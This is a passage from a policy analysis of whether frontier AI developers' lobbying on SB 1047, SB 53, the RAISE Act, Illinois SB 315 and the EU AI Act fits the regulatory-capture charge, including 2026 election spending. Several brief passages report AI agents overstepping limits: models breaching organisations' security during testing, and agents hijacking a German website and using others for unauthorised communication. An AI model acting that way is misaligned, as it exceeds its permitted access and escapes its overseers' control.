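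Big companies were therefore paying for an organisation that circulated the claim that big companies wanted the bill. The claim could still be true, because a lobbyist may be right about how a law would affect somebody else. Membership fees also do not prove that the companies controlled the organisation. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to groups that did, but cautioned that members do not necessarily share all of a trade group's positions. Lovely reports in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, which her op-ed did not mention. That funding is a reason for disclosure, but it is weak evidence about why she held her view.

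Many small actors also spoke for themselves. A petition to the governor, *Open Letter*, carried 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates. Most signatories were founders, engineers and academics, but employees of Meta, Google, Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI also signed, as did three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its crypto business. The founder of Nous Research, which builds open models, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. But Fortune (2024) reported that several AI start-ups supported the bill, as did Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

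Opponents also meant different things by "small". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would catch early-stage companies, because several in which it had invested had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company can spread $100 million across several models, salaries and offices. A start-up that does spend $100 million on one training run has little in common with the "budding coders" in Li's article.

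Wiener replied to both investors in July with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He denied Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count. Andreessen Horowitz answered that executives would have to swear to vague predictions about risk. This was a fairer criticism, and the legislature later amended the provision. Midha's claim that developers must prove their models "can't possibly" be used for harm was wrong. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely checked it against the bill, which required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Andreessen Horowitz's August letter quoted the same passage.

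### How much did the letters rely on the charge?

If the charge of capture held the coalition together, it should be prominent in what the partners wrote. Almost every letter contained a mild form of the charge, a warning that the bill would hurt start-ups or open-source developers. Far fewer contained the accusation that large developers had sought the bill or would gain from it.

Midha made the accusation in an interview meant to get listeners to call their legislators. Six weeks later, his firm sent Wiener a formal 14-page letter listing seven main objections. The letter mentioned the benefit to "big tech" in one sentence about the cost of lawyers. Elsewhere it covered China, vague wording, jobs leaving California and interference with interstate commerce. The firm also boasted that "nearly every major developer and investor" had pushed back against the bill or was worried about it, which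 is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture by major developers.

The NetChoice letter, from groups that said they came from "across the ideological spectrum", did not make the charge. It argued that the harms were theoretical and that the bill regulated development instead of misuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work.

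About 75 signatories of the petition against the bill added a message to the governor, and most did not mention regulatory capture. Five used the words "regulatory capture", and a few more complained about oligopolies or large incumbents. About two dozen mentioned innovation, about a dozen mentioned open-source or open-weight models, and two mentioned China. The signatories aren't a representative sample, but they were free to write what they liked, so their messages give some idea of what individual opponents cared about.

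Most of the partners would probably have opposed SB 1047 even without the charge that it served large developers. Large companies disliked the liability, free-market groups dislike regulating products in advance, and people who build on open models feared losing them. The charge mattered more to how the alliance looked. A California Democrat could more comfortably oppose the bill to defend students and small firms against Google than to spare Google from a safety law. CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* reprinted Li's line about "little tech" within a day of its publication. The House members and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, also cited Li's article.

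Andrew Ng's letter to readers after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), shows what different opponents of the bill did. He thanked Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz for organising the community and Garry Tan for organising Y Combinator. He credited Li and her Stanford institute with making contact with politicians, and Yann LeCun with arguing for open research. Ng had earlier called the bill's proposed five-person board "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture" in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. This warning was about what might happen to a regulator and, unlike his remarks in 2023, did not depend on anyone's motives.

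### The supporters and the veto

The bill's supporters were a coalition too, though a narrower one. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, backed the bill, and the youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic offered cautious support after amendments. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), four professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it did not require a licence or permission to train a model.

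Supporters of SB 1047 thought talk of regulatory capture should have ended when the largest companies opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* said that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved the bill's critics "exactly wrong", but that the critics still called it a big-company plot. This rebuts anyone who claimed that these three companies were behind the bill. It doesn't answer Lofgren and Eshoo, who worried about the bill's effects and had said nothing about who wanted it. Nor does it answer Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who made the familiar point about compliance costs in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* without alleging any plot.

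Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that differed from most of the coalition's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not mention start-ups, open source or capture.

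A bill that met Newsom's first objection would have covered more small developers. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. On both points he was closer to Wiener than to many of the groups celebrating the veto. The coalition had supplied some of his reasoning, since CalChamber and Li had both attacked the compute and cost thresholds, and he shared the general worry about innovation. But a veto message contains only the reasons a governor is willing to publish, so readers can't tell from it how much weight Newsom privately gave to the investors, to Pelosi or to the 32 leading AI companies that he noted were based in his state.

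The alliance between large companies and self-described defenders of small ones outlasted the bill. Within five weeks, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz issued a joint appeal against heavy regulation, as *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences, join hands in plea against AI* (2024) reports. A later *List of Supporting Organizations* from the Senate Commerce Committee, apparently for the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws, listed Andreessen Horowitz alongside Google, Meta, the Cato Institute and the Meat Institute. Companies of any size could unite behind a single national standard, and the case for it didn't require blaming anyone.

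### The money moves into elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light federal regulation and has a separate arm for Democrats. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network started with more than $100 million, and its commitments later reached $140 million. Its model was Fairshake, a crypto industry group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friendly candidates and punishing critics.

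Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, one of its co-founders, had written to the California members of Congress after the SB 1047 veto, urging them to enact the parts of the bill they had praised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. Even with that condition, a gift that covers a group's other work can make it easier to raise and spend money on campaigns.

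The two networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

The $8 million spent against Bores may not explain his defeat. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race*, notes that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. AI groups also spent more to help Bores than to hurt him. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda, so Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, an author of AI regulation, did not remove a vote for regulation. Kovacevich, of Chamber of Progress, thought such spending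 was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" who might lead a push for regulation without consulting the industry.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman had given $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give another $25 million. He canceled the second gift after strong objections from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

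### What the midterm results show

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won in November, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the total. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Those rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its largest general election spending, about $4.1 million, supported the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Public First's winners included Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, whose bill had started the fight two years earlier.

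Published totals for the spending differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | The Bores race: $19 million from several groups for him, $8 million against | Rogelberg |
| $23 million | The Bores race: Public First and Leading the Future only | NDTV Profit, adding its two figures |
| $21.3 million | The Bores race: the same two networks, from federal records | Sledge |
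| $50.7 million | All congressional primaries, the same two networks | Sledge |
| At least $117 million | The whole election: $54 million by Leading the Future and $63 million by Public First | NDTV Profit, adding its two figures |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI groups together | White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* |

Late spending on Congress does not easily explain the jump from $51 million to $117 million, since Sledge found that the networks cut back sharply after the primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. State races may account for part of the difference. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida. The $63 million for Public First is also the group's own figure and may include costs that federal records do not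 assign to a candidate. White's finding that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races does not contradict Sledge, because White's total includes crypto money, including more than $64 million for a single Senate race in Ohio.

The spending fits the capture charge only in part. If large developers as a group wanted safety rules, their money should have gone to candidates who promised them. Anthropic's side did spend that way, but OpenAI's president funded the other side. Kovacevich blamed Anthropic for the whole contest and doubted that Leading the Future would exist if the company had not promoted state laws. He is a participant in the argument, and he leaves out that his own association was fighting SB 1047 months before Anthropic gave the bill qualified support.

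The winners and their backers did not emphasize capture either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in help from Leading the Future, spoke of "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. In Kansas another group, Alliance for a Better Future, bought an advertisement supporting a Republican who went on to lose. It praised AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Like the capture charge, the advertisement alleged a selfish motive for regulation, but it named left-wing politicians as the beneficiaries instead of large developers. That argument would have been useless for recruiting the Democrats who opposed SB 1047.

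Andreessen Horowitz had cited jobs as a reason to oppose SB 1047, but by 2026 the issue was hurting the industry. Voters were angry about data centres and afraid of losing work to AI, and two-thirds told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Donalds supported state AI regulation despite the $2 million. In his victory speech in Manhattan, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on children, jobs or the environment. In 2024 a Democrat who distrusted large AI companies could side with Andreessen Horowitz against a safety bill, but Lasher, who shared that distrust, wanted regulation.

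## Have the large developers lobbied for the rules or against them?

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic withheld its support until the legislature had softened the bill. The capture charge implies the opposite, that large developers should support strict rules while a bill can still be changed. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding federal rules, which fits the charge better.

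The table gives each company's own position where its letters, its statements or press reports show one. A company marked with a dash may still have taken a position, or may belong to a trade association that opposes the bill. The last column includes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Developer | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | EU AI Act |
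|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, even after amendments | Asked that other commitments count as compliance; accepted the law after it passed; asked for a stricter version in 2026 | Says it supported the law | Supported | Sought lighter duties in 2022; signed the code in 2025 |
| Anthropic | No support at first; qualified support after amendments | Supported before passage | Says it helped to pass the law | Supported, and asked for amendments | Signed the code |
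| Google | Opposed unless amended | — | — | No reply to reporters | Sought lighter duties; signed the code |
| Meta | Opposed | — | — | No reply to reporters | Refused to sign the code |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers; its trade groups opposed | — | — | — | Sought lighter duties; signed the code |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported | — | — | No reply to reporters | Signed only the safety chapter of the code |

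### The letters against SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that the companies attacked in June 2024 was stricter than the one that reached Governor Newsom. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), it would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, with tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed yearly certificates of compliance and accredited auditors. Fines could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The committee still judged the duties "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

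Legislative staff listed Google as opposed to the bill unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", Transformer reported. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to the core of the bill. He complained to Wiener that developers would have to meet standards nobody had yet written, and that those who publish open-source models would face "unrealistic obligations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Like other open-source supporters, he feared the bill would threaten future releases, including Meta's own Llama. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google contained little about the bill's whistleblower protections, though employees of AI companies had been asking for them.

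OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, after the legislature had amended the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. It accepted state regulation of subjects such as hiring bias, deepfakes and power plants.

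OpenAI's letter gives little support to one possible defence of the capture charge, that the company was holding out for a federal rule it could shape more easily. In the letter, OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress that would have given legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, widened researchers' access to computing and paid for AI education. None would have licensed models or forced developers to test them. OpenAI did not use the letter to ask for the licence that Altman had described fifteen months earlier, though it was an obvious chance to do so if the company still wanted one.

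The trade associations did not change their position either. In late August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Its coalition preferred a national approach and pointed out that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments.

Elon Musk was the exception. CalMatters (2024) listed him among the bill's supporters, and the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reported his view that California should pass it. His company, xAI, was training models large enough for the bill to cover. But xAI was only a year old and was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so it was more like the newcomers an entry barrier should hurt than the incumbents it should help.

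### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is the most useful test because the company specified the changes it wanted while the legislature could still make them. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in its current form but would support it if legislators accepted all its amendments.

Under Anthropic's proposal, any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a safety plan. The company would decide what the plan contained, but the state could punish it for lying about the plan. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the plan's quality, and a developer whose plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic called this deterrence and contrasted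 it with "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sets standards and fines companies that miss them before anyone has been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own policy had taken its leaders months to write, and applying it to a single product had exposed many ambiguities.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. The table lists Anthropic's main requests and the result of each. It draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, and on a second letter, in which Anthropic (2024) assessed the new text for Newsom.

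| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, punish only missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general may still seek a court order earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency takes over its guidance, thresholds and rules for auditors |
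| Let the quality of a safety plan count in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy | The bill no longer names deletion or shutdown as a remedy |
| Exempt anyone who adapts a covered model for less than $10 million, or 10 per cent of its original cost if that is higher | Exempts anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing |
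| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | The shorter deadline stays |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Mostly kept, with lighter duties for contractors |

Some amendments strengthened the bill, though others weakened it. Developers would have to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, whereas the earlier version required them to send these documents to the Division. Rules for auditors became binding, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report could face a fine.

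Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own version. It believed the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and thought companies like itself could manage the burden. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the bill's advantages and drawbacks but did not ask Newsom to sign it.

Most of these requests would have lightened the duties on every covered developer, including Anthropic. Two would also have protected smaller companies, which is the opposite of what a company trying to build an entry barrier would want. One was the $10 million exemption for adapting a model, which Anthropic said would confine the duties to larger, better-resourced companies. The other would have let the state raise the bill's thresholds over time so that it covered fewer models.

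The pricing provision in the June version of SB 1047 required developers and cloud companies to publish a uniform price schedule and forbade unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in deciding who got access and at what price. This might have helped a start-up that had to buy computing from the same companies that supplied its larger competitors. Anthropic, which Amazon and Google both backed, asked legislators to remove the provision, arguing that it had nothing to do with catastrophes and might disturb the market. Calvin says start-ups also had doubts about how it would work. Even so, legislators dropped a rule meant to protect fair access after a large developer asked them to, which in Carpenter and Moss's terms looks more like corrosive capture than an entry barrier.

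Anthropic had something to gain from the bill. It already had a safety policy and had applied it to two product launches, and it complained that some companies still had no policy or only a vague one. A legal duty to have one would have cost those companies more than it cost Anthropic. But those companies could spend $100 million on one model. The bill could have shifted costs from one rich developer to another without affecting the small firms that critics were defending when they alleged regulatory capture.

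### Europe, where small developers lobbied too

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper, which Time magazine published in June 2023. The EU was deciding whether to treat general-purpose models as "high-risk", a category with heavy duties under the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time also reported that Google and Microsoft had urged the EU to put the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to a risky purpose, not on the company that made it. About a week after his Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He took this back within days.

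The companies' request would have moved costs from large firms to small ones. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model would have had to meet the high-risk duties, while OpenAI would not have. Large developers would then have gained at the expense of small firms, as people who allege regulatory capture claim, but they would have gained because the rules on them were lighter.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that 86 per cent of the meetings senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with industry. The figure measures only access, since officials who meet a company may still refuse what it asks for.

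Two small European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, also wanted lighter rules, and in the autumn of 2023 they lobbied against binding duties on foundation models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped Mistral. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the start-ups' lobbying had served the large American companies, and critics repeated the argument when Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral in February 2024. Mistral had its own reason to oppose the duties, since they would have applied to its models. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, added more for those trained with over 10²⁵ computing operations and exempted many open models from some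 paperwork.

In Europe, large and small developers both lobbied against the stricter rules that some officials and parliamentarians wanted. When the code of practice appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### From disclosure to audits

OpenAI soon cited the European code in asking California for lighter rules. On 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, its chief global affairs officer proposed in a letter to Newsom that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). PYMNTS quotes his argument that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He also wanted California to accept agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),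 the federal office that runs voluntary tests of models. OpenAI (2025) published a version of the letter that warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state regulation of transistors.

Under Lehane's proposal, a voluntary agreement with a federal office could have satisfied a state law, and OpenAI already had such an agreement. A company can reasonably object to writing the same report twice, but this was a request for a lighter duty, made when the capture charge predicts a request for a heavier one. Anthropic's support for SB 53 before it passed fits the charge better, although the bill required much less than SB 1047 had.

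In New York, industry pressure appears to have weakened the RAISE Act. The legislature's first version included independent audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, the state dropped them after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

Illinois put the audits back with SB 315, the best evidence so far that large developers want strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill in May 2026. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that both supported it throughout its passage, which ended in a 110–0 House vote. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it because certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist.

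Some of the opposition came from smaller companies. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, said in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert 2026) that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. The two best-known developers thus supported an audit rule that a start-up group opposed, as the charge predicts. However, the law exempts small companies from audits by setting a revenue threshold of $500 million. Kudon's stronger point was that fast-growing companies may soon reach that threshold.

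Anthropic also helped shape the final amendments, as did Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation. The amendments defined who could act as an auditor, protected proprietary information, delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change. The maximum fine is $3 million per violation. That is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that must have an audit, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the first version of SB 1047, the developer of a $1 billion model could have been fined up to $100 million.

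Google, Meta and xAI did not respond when NBC asked about SB 315, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The bill applied to large developers generally, so two endorsements do not show that all of them supported it.

### The change of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond disclosure when Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones. Two years earlier the company had objected to a new state agency and to almost any enforcement before harm occurred. Amodei said the risks had been too vague for lawmakers to target then but had since become clear. He said this was true above all in cybersecurity, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. He promised substantial money to promote the company's legislative proposals.

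Anthropic had partly announced this change in its August 2024 letter, where it wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers knew which precautions worked. Amodei's essay appeared a little under two years later. The letter is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented a belief to suit its market position in 2026, but the company could still have expected all along to benefit once it had mastered the tests.

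OpenAI moved later and further from its earlier position. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by expanding the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had wanted to satisfy the law's duties by other means. Its stated aim was now to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). One proposal would require developers to notify any organisation whose security their models broke during development or testing, if the models viewed, changed or destroyed protected material. OpenAI's own models had done this kind of thing, so the duty would certainly apply to the company.

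In an essay published on OpenAI's website on 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and wanted states to keep passing laws until then. He also endorsed a Californian bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, whereas OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 that biological risks belonged to the federal government. The bill does, however, rely on federal screening standards.

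He endorsed four California bills, but the endorsements are weaker evidence than they look because the legislature had already passed all four. By then, OpenAI's formal support could influence only whether the governor signed them. Newsom signed two the same day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*.

| Bill | Who has the main new duties |
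|---|---|
| SB 813 | Independent organisations that want the state to recognise them as assessors of AI risk |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors, who must register and meet standards of independence |
| AB 1864 | Companies that synthesise genes or make the equipment |
| SB 1119 | Companies whose companion chatbots children and teenagers use |

Only SB 1119 mainly burdens companies like OpenAI. Lehane wrote that the bill built on measures already in OpenAI's products, so it may resemble Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless standard. SB 813 and AB 1405 could matter more later, because a state that already recognises assessors can more easily require developers to use them.

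Lehane also said that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The testimony confirms this for SB 315, but the description is generous for SB 53, since OpenAI spent August 2025 asking for a way to avoid the bill's separate duties and spoke more favorably of it only after it had passed. He was more candid about the four bills, admitting that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them earlier and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

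### Do they want a barrier or the weakest rule available?

One explanation of this history is that the capture charge was wrong about 2024 and has become more accurate since. Leading developers now have practice with tests and audits, so compulsory ones might hurt them less than they would hurt companies trying to catch up. Another explanation is that developers support the weakest rule they think they can get, and public alarm has made that rule stricter.

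A company that wants safety rules to keep out competitors would likely ask for strict duties while legislators are still drafting. It would also likely oppose exemptions for smaller competitors, or prefer fixed thresholds that newcomers will soon cross, and keep asking for strict rules when no harsher bill threatens it. Anthropic's 2026 proposal fits the first and last of these, since hardly anyone with power in Washington was proposing to let the government block models. OpenAI's record fits the pattern poorly. Lehane asked Congress to spare start-ups, small developers and researchers, and wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Such statements take little effort to write, but a company's opponents can quote them if it later lobbies for a wider law.

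If companies want as little regulation as possible, their support for a rule should depend on how likely a worse one is. They should endorse bills late, ask for delays and narrower duties, and prefer rules that match what they already do. OpenAI did nearly all of this. It opposed SB 1047 when a veto was possible, tried in 2025 to have other commitments count as compliance, and backed legislation in Illinois after California and New York had legislated. By the time it asked for national rules, reporters had revealed that its agents had hijacked a German website and used more than ten others for unauthorised communication. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described its state campaign as a fallback after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation had stalled. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented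 the same campaign as states building towards a national standard.

This explanation doesn't easily account for OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, which included annual audits. New York's legislature had just dropped audits under pressure, and the trade associations were again lobbying against them. OpenAI could have stayed neutral and left the lobbying to the associations. Even Nathan Calvin, who had worked for SB 1047's sponsor and had often criticised the company, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI may have valued a uniform rule across the states more than it disliked an annual audit, or it may have expected Illinois to keep the audits regardless of its position.

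People who know the companies disagree along similar lines. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. But the moat he described came mainly from investors and chip suppliers seeing the leaders as the safest bet, which could happen without any law. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, complained that the companies were not asking for more oversight by that office and instead wanted to set their own terms and pick their own evaluators. His employer evaluates models for them, so he knows the practice well and has a stake in how it develops. His criticism fits the companies' voluntary plans better than Anthropic's bill, under which the government would either test models itself or authorise the organisations that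 do.

The companies say they changed their minds because AI became more dangerous. If so, we would expect them to accept rules that cost them a great deal, including rules that don't apply to their competitors. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a desire for a minimal rule, because the incidents that could have persuaded executives of the danger also made legislators more likely to act. Musk's support for SB 1047 and Anthropic's 2024 forecast came before those incidents, so they are better evidence of sincere concern than anything OpenAI said in September 2026.

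The amendments that companies seek when Congress considers bills would be more informative. A developer that wants a barrier to competitors would try to lower the thresholds or remove exemptions, while one that wants a minimal rule would ask for later deadlines, smaller fines and a federal law that replaces stricter state ones. A developer that had changed its mind about the danger would defend the costly duties even when a milder bill had enough votes to pass. Lehane's essay said that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it did not name a bill, so the company could still do any of these.

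## What do the rules cost, and do small developers have to pay?

A ten-person start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the California and New York laws. Both apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. The claim that safety rules serve large developers holds only if small developers cannot afford to comply, so it is weak for these two laws. It is stronger for the EU AI Act, which has a compute threshold ten times lower and no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models.

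### Thresholds, duties and fines

A compute threshold measures the model, a cost threshold measures the training run, and a revenue threshold measures the company. SB 1047 combined compute with training cost, according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). SB 53 combined compute with revenue (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York adopted SB 53's compute and revenue figures when it amended the RAISE Act.

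| Rule | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Those that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations for over $100 million, or adapt one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations for over $10 million | Safety plan, precautions, means of shutdown, audits, incident reports within 72 hours | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, then 30 per cent |
| SB 53, smaller frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue of $500 million or less | Short transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None under the law's own provision on fines |
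| SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework, risk assessments and an anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same two groups as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay towards the regulator's costs | For large developers, $1 million, then $3 million |
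| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of any revenue | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers of any revenue; the Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations qualifies | The same, plus model testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The same |

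The EU's voluntary code of practice adds no fines of its own, but a developer that declines to sign must show compliance another way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites larger European fines, of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, but those are for practices the Act bans outright.

The short report that California and New York require has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer can put them in a model card, the summary that companies usually publish with a new model. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told CIO Dive that smaller developers' transparency duty under SB 53 was "much more circumscribed". Both states' main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that published nothing would break the law, but the attorney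 general could not fine it under those provisions. In California, its employees could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger.

The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

New York's original Act would have covered more young companies. According to Cooley, it applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The law firm Burgher Gray objected in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that written protocols, annual reviews and five years of record-keeping suited large enterprises and could deter experiments at early-stage companies. The Act would have covered such a company only after it had spent more than $100 million on computing, but it could have spent that much before earning anything. The amendment met most of this objection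 by replacing the spending test with the revenue test. It may have gone too far, since a company can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model long before it earns $500 million.

### Which companies do the laws cover now?

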